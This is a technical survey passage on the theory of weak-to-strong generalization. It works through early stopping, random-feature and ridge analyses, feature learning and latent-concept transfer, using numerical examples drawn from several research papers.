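Suppose the target has mean square 1 and lies in a direction with eigenvalue 1. The supervisor gets this component exactly right but adds an error with mean square 0.1 in a direction with eigenvalue 0.01.

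| Training time | Share of the target learned | Share of the error learned | Student's true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.010 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.049 | 0.0003 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.181 | 0.0033 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

At time 5, the student has learned almost all of the target and about 5% of the supervisor's error. Its squared loss is then $e^{-10} + 0.1\,(1-e^{-0.05})^2$, or about 0.0003. With unlimited training, the loss rises to 0.1, the same as the supervisor's.

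The misfit alone isn't enough to determine when to stop training. It falls throughout training, from 0.233 at time 1 to 0.091 at time 5 and eventually to zero. At time 1 the student is still worse than its supervisor, despite the larger misfit, because much of the misfit comes from parts of the target that the student hasn't learned yet.

### Why the supervisor's error limits the student's

The supervisor in this example is more favourable than the theory allows, because it gets the target's component exactly right and has an error only in another direction. A narrow network that has minimized its true loss can't do this. The best function its features can express is a projection of the target, so its error is orthogonal to its output. With a loss of 0.1, its component along the target must be 0.9, which leaves an error of $0.1^2 = 0.01$ in the target's direction and 0.09 elsewhere.

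Early stopping can remove most of the 0.09, but the student can't learn more of the target than its supervisor's outputs contain. If all of the 0.09 lies at eigenvalue 0.01, the student's loss is 0.0115 at time 5 and never falls below about 0.0106, which is close to the square of the supervisor's loss.

Medvedev and colleagues prove a lower limit of this kind for any target. It follows from a short geometric argument. Let $L$ be the supervisor's loss, and scale the target to mean square 1. The supervisor's mean square and its average product with the target are then both $1-L$. Early stopping multiplies each of the supervisor's components by a number between 0 and 1, which implies $\mathbb{E}[f_s^2]\le\mathbb{E}[f_sf_w]$. The student must therefore lie in a ball centred on $f_w/2$ with radius $\tfrac12\sqrt{1-L}$. The target is at distance $\tfrac12\sqrt{1+3L}$ from the centre, so

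$$L(f_s,f^*)\;\ge\;\tfrac14\left(\sqrt{1+3L}-\sqrt{1-L}\right)^2 .$$

The right-hand side is close to $L^2$ for small $L$ and never below $\tfrac34L^2$. At $L = 0.1$ it is 0.0092, so no student of an optimally trained supervisor could reach the 0.0003 in the table. The same argument applies to students of any width, and to a ridge penalty with unlimited weak labels, since the penalty also multiplies components by numbers between 0 and 1.

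Medvedev and colleagues also consider chains, in which each student labels data for the next. No student in the chain can increase the mean square of the outputs, so the last student's loss is at least $(1-\sqrt{1-L})^2$, which is at least $L^2/4$. A chain could therefore lower the constant factor but not raise the exponent of $L$ above 2.

These limits exist because such students can only shrink what they copy. In the example, multiplying the student's outputs by 1/0.9 would remove the remaining error too, but choosing that factor requires information about the target that the weak labels don't contain.

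### What a quadratic improvement means

An improvement is quadratic if the student's loss is of the order of $L^2$, where $L$ is the supervisor's loss. Ignoring constant factors, a supervisor with a loss of 0.1 then produces a student with a loss of 0.01, and a supervisor with a loss of 0.01 produces a student with a loss of 0.0001. The ceiling's loss is zero for an infinitely wide student, so the performance gap recovered is about $1-L$. It grows as the supervisor becomes more accurate, from 90% in the first case to 99% in the second.

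Medvedev and colleagues prove a quadratic improvement for linear networks, where $\sigma(z)=z$. For example, suppose the target lies in one direction with eigenvalue 1, and a million other directions each have eigenvalue 0.00001. On average, the target direction contributes 1 to a random feature's mean square, and the other directions together contribute 10. A supervisor with few features can't separate the target from the other directions. Oliveira and Paquette's formulas for such networks give the following losses when the student stops training at the best time.

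| Supervisor's features | Supervisor's loss | Student's loss | Supervisor's loss ÷ student's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.092 | 0.0085 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.000098 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 0.00099 | 0.00000098 | 1,010 |

Giving the supervisor ten times as many features reduces its loss by a factor of about ten and the student's loss by a factor of nearly a hundred. The supervisor's errors are spread thinly over a million directions that the student learns slowly, and its training stops before it learns much of any of them.

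For ReLU networks, the 2025 theorem has a smaller exponent. It assumes that inputs with $d$ coordinates are spread evenly over a sphere. The eigendirections can then be grouped by degree, with linear functions in degree 1, functions such as the product of two coordinates in degree 2, and so on. For a target of degree $k$ and a supervisor with loss $L$ and at least on the order of $d^{2k}$ units, the student's loss is at most on the order of $L^{1.49}$. Ignoring constants, a supervisor's loss of 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.001 for the student, compared with 0.0001 for a quadratic improvement. Because this is only an upper bound, the theorem left open whether ReLU students could do better.

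### The sharper analysis of 2026

Oliveira and Paquette answer this for targets of a single degree, under an assumption about random features. They let the input dimension $d$ grow, give the supervisor $d^\alpha$ units and make the student infinitely wide. There are about $d^j$ directions of degree $j$, each with an eigenvalue of order $d^{-(j+1)}$, so higher degrees take longer to learn. The supervisor can represent a target of degree $k$ only if $\alpha$ exceeds $k$. The supervisor's loss is then of order $d^{-(\alpha-k)}$, and a student whose training is stopped at the right time has a loss of order $d^{-2(\alpha-k)}$, the square of the supervisor's.

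For a target of degree 2 and a supervisor with $d^5$ units, the supervisor's loss is of order $d^{-3}$. At the stopping time suited to the target, the 2025 bound limits the student's loss to about $d^{-4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The new formula gives $d^{-6}$. For targets of this degree, the 2025 bound implies an improvement only if the supervisor has more than $d^4$ units, while the new analysis requires more than $d^2$.

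Their explanation splits the student's loss into bias and variance over repeated draws of the supervisor's random features. In the earlier example, the component of 0.9 is the same in every draw, while the errors elsewhere vary and average to zero. An average of many supervisors would therefore have a loss of about 0.01, and the early-stopped student gets close to this with only one supervisor. Xu and colleagues' theory did not explain why training would move the student towards the average of its possible supervisors. Here, it does so because of the order in which gradient descent learns the eigendirections.

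The improvement also depends on how long the student trains. Suppose the target has degree 2 and the supervisor has $d^7$ units, so the supervisor's loss is of order $d^{-5}$. The table omits constants in the student's loss and logarithmic factors in the training time. ReLU networks have no directions of odd degree above 1, so the degrees are 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

| Highest degree learned when training stops | Training time | Student's loss | Improvement |
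|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $d^2$ | Constant | None, worse than the supervisor |
| 2 | $d^3$ | $d^{-10}$ | Quadratic |
| 4 | $d^5$ | $d^{-10}$ | Quadratic |
| 6 | $d^7$ | $d^{-7}$ | Exponent 1.4 |
| 8 | $d^9$ | $d^{-5}$ | None |

The improvement is quadratic if the highest degree the student has learned is between the target's degree $k$ and the midpoint of $k$ and $\alpha$ (the midpoint is 4.5 here). Past the midpoint it weakens, and it disappears once the student has learned degrees at or beyond $\alpha$, where most of the supervisor's error lies. The stopping time therefore doesn't have to be exact. In this example, the student can train for about $d^2$ times as long as necessary and keep the quadratic improvement.

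### Targets with several components

A target that combines several degrees can require incompatible stopping times. Oliveira and Paquette give two examples in which most of the target has degree 2 and a small part has degree 4.

In the first, the supervisor has $d^3$ units and the degree-4 part has a mean square of order $1/d$. The supervisor learns the main part but almost none of the degree-4 part, so its loss is also of order $1/d$. Early stopping removes the supervisor's errors on the main part, but the student can't recover the degree-4 part, which is almost entirely missing from the weak labels. The student's loss therefore remains of order $1/d$ at every stopping time, and the student improves on the supervisor by at most a constant factor, even though the supervisor's loss approaches zero as $d$ grows.

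In the second example, the supervisor has $d^5$ units and can learn both parts, and the small part has a mean square of order $d^{-5}$. The supervisor's loss is of order $d^{-3}$, so a quadratic improvement would give $d^{-6}$. If the student stops before learning degree 4, it misses the small part, which adds a loss of order $d^{-5}$. If it continues, it copies enough of the supervisor's degree-4 errors to add a loss of the same order. The student's best possible loss is therefore of order $d^{-5}$, which is the supervisor's loss raised to the power 5/3.

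More generally, if $\alpha$ exceeds the target's highest degree $k$, then for every mixture of components, a student stopped at any degree that is at least $k$ and less than $\alpha$ has a lower loss than its supervisor by a factor of some power of $d$. That power shrinks as the stopping degree approaches $\alpha$. A student that stops before learning part of the target still gains by a power of $d$ if the missing part is negligible compared with the supervisor's loss.

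The 2026 results are more precise than those of 2025, but Oliveira and Paquette derive their formulas for Gaussian features and assume without proof that ReLU features on a sphere have the same losses in the limit. Simulations with a degree-2 target, $d^3$ supervisor units and dimensions of 8, 16 and 28 agree closely with the formulas. The ReLU theorem of Medvedev and colleagues doesn't need this assumption, and it also applies when the dimension stays fixed and only the supervisor's width grows. The newer analysis doesn't cover that case, or students of finite width.

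### Faster scaling with more true labels

In both of these analyses, the supervisor has unlimited, noise-free labels. In their paper on random-feature ridge regression, Wu and colleagues instead give the supervisor $n$ noisy labels and ask how quickly each model's loss falls as $n$ grows. Both models use a ridge penalty in place of early stopping. The two network sizes, the penalties and the number of weak labels may all scale as powers of $n$.

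Suppose the eigenvalues fall as $1/k^2$, the target's squared components fall as $1/k^3$, the label noise has variance 1, and both networks are very wide. The penalty then determines roughly how many directions a model fits. A supervisor that fits $K$ directions has a loss of about $K/n$ from noise plus about $1/(2K^2)$ from the part of the target it misses. The total is smallest when $K$ is of order $n^{1/3}$, which gives a loss of order $n^{-2/3}$.

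If the supervisor's penalty is too small and the supervisor fits $n^{2/3}$ directions, its loss falls only as $n^{-1/3}$. With a million true labels, it fits 10,000 directions and has a loss of about 0.01. A student with a larger penalty could fit only the first 100 directions. Given at least on the order of 10,000 weak labels, the student would have a loss of about 0.00015, with about 0.0001 from copied noise and 0.00005 from the part of the target it misses. Halving the supervisor's loss takes about eight times as many true labels, while halving the student's takes fewer than three times as many.

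Wu and colleagues prove that a suitable student can always improve the exponent when noise dominates the supervisor's loss. The student can reach the best possible exponent even if the supervisor's loss doesn't fall at all as $n$ grows, and they confirmed this in simulations with 20,000 input directions. But if the supervisor's size and penalty already give it the best exponent, no student can improve on it.

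The student can also improve on the supervisor's exponent when the supervisor's error comes mainly from its limited width. Suppose the target's squared components fall as $1/k^5$, with the same eigenvalues as before. A supervisor with $n^{0.3}$ features and a small penalty has a loss of order $n^{-0.6}$. By the paper's formulas, a student with $n^{0.6}$ features, $n$ weak labels and a penalty that limits it to about $n^{0.2}$ directions has a loss of order $n^{-0.8}$, the best exponent for this target. This kind of gain requires a student wider than its supervisor and a target concentrated enough in the high-eigenvalue directions, and it doesn't depend on label noise.

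Wu and colleagues find that this second gain disappears when weak labels are unlimited, whereas Medvedev and colleagues' student gains under that condition. The two results are compatible because unlimited labels make the penalty negligible in the ridge analysis, while early stopping still constrains the student however many labels it has. Early stopping also separates directions more sharply than a ridge penalty does. In the first example of this section, the best ridge penalty would give the student a loss of 0.0050, compared with 0.0003 for early stopping, because a penalty large enough to suppress the error also removes a noticeable share of the target. Wu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't directly capture early stopping.

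### Why the earlier scaling result was negative

Wu and colleagues contrast their result with that of Ildiz and colleagues, who found that even the best supervisor can't improve the scaling law of a ridgeless linear student. They attribute the difference to regularization and the number of features. A ridgeless student fits every weak label exactly, so it must fit as many directions as its data allow, whereas a student with a ridge penalty and an adjustable width can fit fewer.

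The two papers also use different baselines for the student. Ildiz and colleagues compare it with an identical student trained on true labels, whereas Wu and colleagues compare it with its own supervisor, which learns from $n$ noisy labels and may have the wrong penalty or too few features. Measured against a model trained on true labels, Wu and colleagues' result is much less of a reversal, because the best exponent over all choices of size and penalty is the same for a student trained on weak labels as for a model trained directly on the $n$ true labels.

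## Theories in which the student's features change

Most of the exact results above keep the student's features fixed, but in full fine-tuning a student can gain features it didn't start with and lose ones it had. This difference may matter in practice, since Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues got larger gains from training all the weights than from training only a linear head.

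### How one gradient step changes the features

Feature learning is training that changes the representation to suit the task. A simple way to study it is to take a single gradient step on the first layer of a small network, an approach that Moniri and Hassani take from Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*. The network is

$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x).$$

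Unlike in a random-feature network, training changes the first-layer weights $w_j$ and not the outer weights $a_j$. If training rewards outputs that correlate with the labels $y_i$, one step of size $\eta$ adds the following to the weights of unit $j$:

$$\eta\,a_j\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x_i)\,x_i .$$

With random weights and many input dimensions, the slope $\sigma'$ is almost unrelated to any particular direction. Every unit therefore moves by a multiple of nearly the same vector, the average of the label times the input.

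Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the label is $x_1 + (x_2^2-1)$. The product of the label and $x_1$ averages 1, while the product of the label and $x_2$ averages 0 because large positive and large negative values of $x_2$ raise the label equally. The step therefore turns the units towards $x_1$ but not towards $x_2$, even though $x_2$ accounts for two thirds of the label's variance.

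The information exponent measures this difficulty. It is the lowest degree of trend (1 for linear, 2 for quadratic, and so on) in the function that links a direction to the label. If a direction has exponent $k$, gradient training pulls a unit towards it with a strength proportional to $m^{k-1}$, where the alignment $m$ is the cosine of the current angle between the unit and the direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a randomly initialized unit has an alignment of about 0.01. The table leaves out constant factors.

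| Function of the direction | Information exponent | Pull at alignment 0.01 | Pull at alignment 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $z^2-1$ | 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |

A model that starts from random weights may therefore miss a direction that a pretrained model can learn easily.

### Hard signals that occur alongside easy ones

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that a student can learn what its supervisor missed without pretraining. In the paper's model, each example consists of three patches, like regions of an image. Two patches contain signals that depend on the class, and the third contains noise. Each signal is either easy or hard. An easy signal is a fixed vector for each class. A hard signal is also a class-specific vector, but its sign is random, so both $\nu_1$ and $-\nu_1$ indicate class 1. In a photograph of a dog, the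 face might be the easy signal and the tail the hard one. Some examples contain only easy signals, some only hard signals, and some one of each.

The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch and adds up the results. Any weights that count $\nu_1$ towards class 1 also count $-\nu_1$ against it. The supervisor is therefore right only half the time on hard-only examples, whatever its weights are. After training on enough true labels, it is almost always right when an easy signal is present.

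The student is a two-layer convolutional network whose ReLU units are called filters. One filter can respond to $\nu_1$ and another to $-\nu_1$, and both can add to the score for class 1, so a student with the right weights makes no errors. A randomly initialized filter already responds slightly to one sign and ignores patches with the other. The hard signal therefore acts on that filter as an ordinary linear signal, and the gradient toward it doesn't vanish when the alignment is small.

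In Oh and colleagues' simulation, about 400 of every 1,000 examples are easy-only, 300 are hard-only and 300 have both signals. The examples with both signals contain 300 hard patches, nearly all with correct labels, because the supervisor can rely on the easy signal. The hard-only examples contain 600 hard patches, about half of them with wrong labels. In total, about 600 hard patches have correct labels and 300 have wrong ones. The correct and wrong labels in the hard-only examples cancel out, so the student learns the hard signal from the examples with both signals.

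The outcome depends on the number of weak labels, $n$. With little data, the student memorizes the noise patches and fits all the weak labels, including the wrong ones. Whether it also learns the hard signal depends on

$$\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\lVert\nu\rVert^4}{\sigma_p^4\,d},$$

where $p_b$ is the share of examples with both signals, $\sigma_p$ is the size of the noise in each direction and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Above a certain constant, the overfitting is benign, and the student's error on hard-only examples shrinks exponentially as this quantity grows. Below a similar constant, the student's overall error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only examples.

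With abundant data, the student learns both signals before it memorizes noise. Oh and colleagues prove that if training stops at a suitable time, the student predicts the true label of every training example, including those the supervisor mislabelled. Their simulation, with a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate, shows all three outcomes.

| Weak labels | Value of the quantity above | Student's test accuracy |
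|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Stays close to the supervisor's |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | Ends above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | 135 | Nearly perfect early on, then falls |

The fall in the last row occurs because an example's influence on training shrinks as the student's prediction approaches its label. Suppose the student now gives the true class a probability of 99% on examples with both signals and 90% on hard-only ones. Per 1,000 examples, the correctly labelled hard patches then have a combined weight of 300 × 0.01 + 300 × 0.1 = 33. The wrongly labelled ones have a weight of 300 × 0.9 = 270, so the student starts to unlearn the hard signal. Oh and colleagues give a similar explanation but do not prove it.

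The simulation illustrates the theorems but doesn't meet their conditions. The proofs require the number of dimensions to be much larger than the square of the number of true labels, and the simulation had 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 true labels. They also require that examples with both signals be much more common than examples with only the hard signal.

Oh and colleagues also ran an experiment on images of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness, replaced the borders with noise, and joined pairs of images whose digits were both even or both odd. The task was to tell even pairs from odd ones. The supervisor was a small fully connected network trained on 500 true labels, and the student was a larger convolutional network. The table gives averages over five runs.

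| Weak labels | Supervisor's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) | Gain | Standard deviation of student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06 | 84.62 | −1.44 | 3.95 |
| 1,000 | 85.93 | 88.34 | 2.41 | 1.28 |
| 1,500 | 86.42 | 88.46 | 2.04 | 2.85 |
| 2,000 | 86.69 | 87.44 | 0.75 | 2.73 |
| 2,500 | 85.86 | 86.55 | 0.69 | 1.22 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts for students that train to completion. But the gain exceeds the standard deviation only with 1,000 weak labels, so the five runs are weak evidence for this pattern.

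### A student that already has the hard direction

In Moniri and Hassani's third model, pretraining supplies the hard part and the supervisor supplies the easy part. The target is

$$f^*(x)=\sigma_e(\beta_e^\top x)+\sigma_h(\beta_h^\top x),$$

where $\beta_e$ is an easy direction with information exponent 1 and $\beta_h$ is a hard one with a higher exponent. Their example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are simple to learn but specific to the language, while logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful in many tasks.

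The supervisor starts from random weights and takes one gradient step on true labels. As with the label $x_1 + (x_2^2-1)$, it learns the easy direction but misses the hard one. The student's initial weights are random apart from an added component along the hard direction $\beta_h$, which represents what it learned in pretraining. The student then takes one gradient step on the supervisor's labels. Moniri and Hassani prove that it learns the easy direction from these labels and stays aligned with the hard one.

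The paper defines alignment with a direction $\beta$ as the length of $W\beta$, where $W$ contains the first-layer weights. Random weights of the size the paper assumes already make this length positive in every direction, so it can't shrink to zero for the supervisor's hard direction, contrary to what the paper states. The result does make sense as a statement about how the step changes the weights.

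Limiting training to one step also keeps the student from forgetting the hard direction, which Moniri and Hassani warn could happen if it trained for too long on the supervisor's labels. They simulated the ridge regression models but not this one.

### Pretraining that narrows the search

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) assume that the student does not start with the exact hard direction, which leaves it more to learn. They study a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, and treat the true score as a sum of separate tasks, each depending on one direction $\theta_k$. Pretraining gives the student a subspace of $s$ dimensions that contains each task's direction, but does not identify the direction within it. Pretraining also gives each task its own group of units. The supervisor is a small network that specializes in one task and has already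 learned a good approximation of that task's direction.

The training procedure differs from the usual one in two ways. First, the student generates its own inputs and the supervisor labels them. These inputs lie almost entirely in the subspace for the supervisor's task, which reduces the search from $d$ dimensions to $s$.

Second, the procedure limits the size of each weak label $z$ and then transforms it into $ze^z$. Suppose the score depends on the direction through $z^4-6z^2+3$, which has an information exponent of 4. In a subspace of 128 dimensions, a random start has an alignment of about 0.09, so the pull toward the direction is proportional to 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The transformed label includes the square of the original label, and that square has a quadratic trend, which lowers the exponent to 2 and makes the pull proportional to 0.09.

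Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant fraction of the task's units then learn the direction in about $s^{3/2}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $d = 1{,}024$ and $s = 128$, this is about 1,400 steps, compared with their estimate of about 100 million for ordinary fine-tuning on true labels. But they also estimate that the supervisor needs on the order of 100 million true labels, so it has already done the longest part of the search.

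The student's final accuracy depends on the supervisor's. The theorem guarantees an alignment of $1-\tilde\varepsilon$, where $\tilde\varepsilon$ is at least on the order of the largest of three quantities: the error in the supervisor's outputs, the error in its direction, and the share of generated inputs that belong to other tasks. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the student ends up closer to the target direction than its supervisor. By contrast, the random-feature student of Medvedev and colleagues can reach a loss on the order of the square of its supervisor's.

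Awano and Suzuki consider the student better because it learns the supervisor's task and keeps its features for other tasks. They prove that these features survive if the other tasks' units initially overlap little with the target subspace, and if those tasks have either enough units or little enough weight in the total score. Under ordinary fine-tuning, units for a related task can turn towards the new direction and lose their old one. In a simulation with two related tasks, the target units reached an alignment of about 0.95 after 10,000 steps on weak labels, and the other task's units kept an alignment near 1.0 with their own direction. After 20 million steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the target units had not converged, and the other task's units had reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the wrong direction.

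Something other than the weak labels protects the features here. The two procedures also use different inputs and transform the labels differently. Fine-tuning on true labels for the same generated inputs might work just as well. All the experiments use synthetic data.

### Pretraining as a starting point

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reduce pretraining to finding one approximate direction. The target is $f(v_*^\top x)$, where $v_*$ has length 1 and $f$ has information exponent at least 3. The inputs vary most along a direction $v$ that is partly aligned with $v_*$. Pretraining finds this direction of greatest variation from unlabelled data, and the student starts there. The supervisor has the same form as the target but a different direction, $v_{\text{weak}}$.

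A student that starts at random fails, even when trained on true labels, if the number of labels grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Yao and colleagues adapt this result from earlier work. The student fails because the pull towards $v_*$ is weak when its alignment with $v_*$ is small. A good enough start puts the student in a region around $v_*$ where the true labels pull it inwards with a strength of at least $\mu$ times its distance from $v_*$. Replacing true labels with weak ones changes the average gradient by at most $\phi$, so the average gradient still pulls the student inwards as long as that distance is greater than $\phi/\mu$.

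They prove that the student stays in this region with high probability. As training continues, the bound on its expected squared distance from $v_*$ falls towards

$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2},$$

where $\delta$ sets the step size and $G$ limits the noise in the gradients. Smaller steps reduce the first term, but only a better supervisor reduces the second.

This bound can't prove a gain over a supervisor inside the region. The average gradient on the weak labels is zero at $v_{\text{weak}}$, so the same argument about the pull implies that the supervisor's distance from the target is at most $\phi/\mu$. The bound on the student's squared distance is at least $2(\phi/\mu)^2$ throughout training. The student is guaranteed to end up closer to the target than its supervisor only if the supervisor lies outside the region, and Yao and colleagues rely on this case to explain the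 gain. The region they can guarantee extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the target, depending on $f$, although their simulations suggest that it can extend to about 50 degrees.

In simulations, students with a good start quickly became more accurate than their supervisor, then drifted back towards its level. A simple geometric model can explain this. Suppose the student's starting direction and the supervisor's direction are both 30 degrees from the target, but their errors are perpendicular. If training moves the student along the shortest path between them, the student is only about 22 degrees from the target at the halfway point, because averaging the two errors gives a smaller one. Nothing in this model prevents the student from representing the supervisor's function, so with unlimited training it reaches the supervisor's direction. The student therefore has to stop training early to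 keep the gain.

Yao and colleagues also tested language models at many stages of pretraining. They used 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B as supervisors. The tasks were judging the harmlessness and helpfulness of chatbot replies. The earliest versions did worse than their supervisors. Performance improved in later versions until it passed that of the supervisors, then levelled off with some fluctuation.

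This is good evidence that pretraining matters on these tasks, but it doesn't test the theory that the student's features change, because each student was a linear head on a frozen network. Yao and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear probes on a saved version closely tracked the accuracy of the student built on it, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. This is unsurprising because both are linear heads on the same features.

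### What the student must have before training

The four models differ in what the student starts with and in what the weak labels add.

| Theory | What the student has at the start | What the weak labels add | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Random weights | Correct labels for examples with both signals | Lower test error than the supervisor, with enough data |
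| Moniri and Hassani | The exact hard direction | The easy direction | Alignment with both directions after one step |
| Awano and Suzuki | A subspace containing the task's direction | The direction within the subspace | Alignment up to the supervisor's error, with other features preserved |
| Yao and colleagues | An approximate direction | A pull towards the target, with some bias | A limit on the distance from the target |

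Yao and colleagues call pretraining an essential prerequisite for weak-to-strong generalization in language models. They acknowledge that students in other settings can gain without it, as Oh and colleagues' student and the random-feature students do. Whether pretraining is necessary depends on whether the weak labels, on some inputs, already carry information about what the supervisor lacks. In Oh and colleagues' data they do, because easy and hard signals occur together. In Moniri and Hassani's model, the easy and hard directions are independent and the weak labels carry essentially no information about the hard one, so the student has to learn it in pretraining.

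This also makes it harder to turn better features into better answers. Neither Moniri and Hassani nor Awano and Suzuki analyse how the student's output layer learns to use its new and old features. If the student fitted that layer to the weak labels, it would ignore any feature that the labels don't depend on, as the earlier linear student did when its supervisor lacked a feature. To address this, Awano and Suzuki suggest a penalty that keeps the output layer close to its pretrained values, but they have not analysed the penalty.

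## Weak supervision as transfer of a latent concept

A pretrained language model can answer the same question in many ways, for example in plain English or in the voice of a pirate. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the student can already do the task and that the weak labels only have to show which of its abilities to use. The paper calls the unobserved variable that determines which ability is used the latent concept. It concludes that ordinary training on weak labels makes the student copy its supervisor's errors, and proposes having the student rewrite the labels before training on them.

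### A student with several concepts

In their model, each concept $k$ is a linear function of the question $x$ with weights $\beta_k$, and the student uses it with probability $\alpha_k$. The student's answers therefore follow a mixture of regressions,

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathcal{N}(y;\,\beta_k^\top x,\,\sigma^2),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of random noise in its answers. The task requires a single concept with weights $\beta_*$, which the student uses with probability $\alpha_*$ before training.

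The supervisor uses the right concept but answers less accurately than the student would. A noisy supervisor has the correct weights $\beta_*$ but adds extra noise with variance $\sigma'^2$, while a biased supervisor has different weights, $\beta_w$.

The theory assumes that the concepts' weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The biased supervisor's weight vector must also be perpendicular to every wrong concept's, so its errors don't resemble any other concept the student might use. The alignment between the supervisor's weights and the right concept's, $a=\beta_*^\top\beta_w$, is between 0 and 1.

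Somerstep and colleagues illustrate this with a pirate persona. They told Falcon-7B, a small language model, to answer as a pirate and asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered in the right voice but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The student should learn the pirate voice, which is the concept, without learning the factual error.

### The error left by ordinary fine-tuning

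The theory models fine-tuning as fitting new weights to the labels, with a penalty of strength $\eta$ on their squared distance from the student's average weights before training, $\bar\beta=\sum_k\alpha_k\beta_k$. The penalty represents anything that keeps the student close to where it started, such as a short training run. The paper draws each input uniformly between −1 and 1, which gives it a variance of 1/3, but the paper's formulas and the examples below treat the variance as 1.

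With enough labels from a biased supervisor, the student's weights approach $(\beta_w+\eta\bar\beta)/(1+\eta)$, a weighted average of the supervisor and the untuned student. Let $\epsilon_w^2$ and $\epsilon_s^2$ be the squared errors of these two models. Proposition 3.2 of Somerstep and colleagues then states that the student's expected loss is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon_w^2}{(1+\eta)^2}+\frac{\eta^2\epsilon_s^2}{(1+\eta)^2}+\frac{\eta\,(1-\alpha_*)(1-a)}{(1+\eta)^2}.$$

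A stronger penalty reduces the first term, which is the error the student copies from its supervisor, but increases the second, which is the error the student keeps from before training. The third term is an interaction between the two. Both the supervisor and the untuned student give the right concept too little weight, so their errors in that direction add up. Expanding the square gives twice this third term, so the bound is valid but slightly loose.

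Suppose the right concept has weights (1, 0, 0), the student's only other concept has weights (0, 1, 0), and the supervisor has weights (0.8, 0, 0.6). The table gives the exact losses for two students, one that rarely uses the right concept before training and one that usually does.

| Model | Loss if $\alpha_*$ = 0.2 | Loss if $\alpha_*$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Untuned student | 1.28 | 0.02 |
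| Student trained with η = 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Student trained with η = 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Student trained with η = 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Without a penalty, both students copy the supervisor exactly, so misfit and gain are both zero, as the misfit theorem implies for a supervisor that a linear student can represent.

With a small penalty, both students do better than their supervisor. In Somerstep and colleagues' model, a small enough penalty always produces a gain if the supervisor is imperfect and its weights have length 1, like those of the student's concepts. Proposition 3.2, which they present as a limitation of training on weak labels, rules out a loss that approaches zero as the number of weak labels grows, but it doesn't rule out a gain. The loss can't approach zero because training can only mix two sources that are both wrong, and no mixture of them equals the target.

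A noisy supervisor is less harmful because its errors average out. An unpenalized student approaches the target but needs more labels. If the supervisor's extra noise has the same variance as the student's own, the student needs about twice as many weak labels as true ones to reach the same accuracy.

Learning from the supervisor conflicts with keeping earlier abilities partly because the student has a single set of weights. Awano and Suzuki's student is less prone to this conflict, partly because it has separate groups of units for different tasks.

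### Comparing the student with its untuned self

The last column of the table shows a problem with measuring success against the supervisor. With $\eta=0.25$, training produces a gain of 0.14 over the supervisor, but the student's loss is 13 times what it was before training. The best penalty here is infinite, which means not training at all.

Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization occurs only if the trained student outperforms the same strong model without weak supervision. They say Burns and colleagues compared the student with its supervisor but not with this baseline. The stricter standard matters most when the student is already good at the task, as a large language model may be at school mathematics.

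Measuring gain from the student's initial accuracy is harder when the untuned model has no natural output for the task, as with a network that still needs a classification head. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also uses this baseline, and estimates it by training a binary classifier head on the strong model. The result then depends on how researchers train that head as well as on what the model learned in pretraining.

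### The convex-hull condition

The student in the table could have done much better if its training had kept the concepts fixed and changed only how much it used each one. The functions available to it would then be the weighted averages of its concepts, which make up the concepts' convex hull. This hull contains the target because the target is one of the concepts.

In the example, the hull consists of the weights $(t, 1-t, 0)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. The member closest to the supervisor is (0.9, 0.1, 0), which has a loss of 0.02. The misfit and the gain are both 0.38. The student excludes the supervisor's weight of 0.6 on the third feature because none of the student's concepts use that feature.

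Proposition 3.4 of Somerstep and colleagues analyses this projection for a finite set of questions. If the correct answers lie in the hull, the expected error of the projected labels is at most the largest squared component of the supervisor's error along any direction from the target into the hull. The example has only one such direction, and the bound is 0.02, compared with a total squared error of 0.40. Somerstep and colleagues contrast their work with that of Charikar and colleagues, but Proposition 3.4 makes the same two assumptions, that the class is convex and that it contains the target.

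The improvement depends on the direction of the supervisor's error. If the supervisor's weights were (0.8, 0.6, 0), its loss would still be 0.40, but its error would point partly towards the student's wrong concept. The projection would be (0.6, 0.4, 0), with a loss of 0.32. The theory excludes this case by requiring the supervisor to be perpendicular to the wrong concepts.

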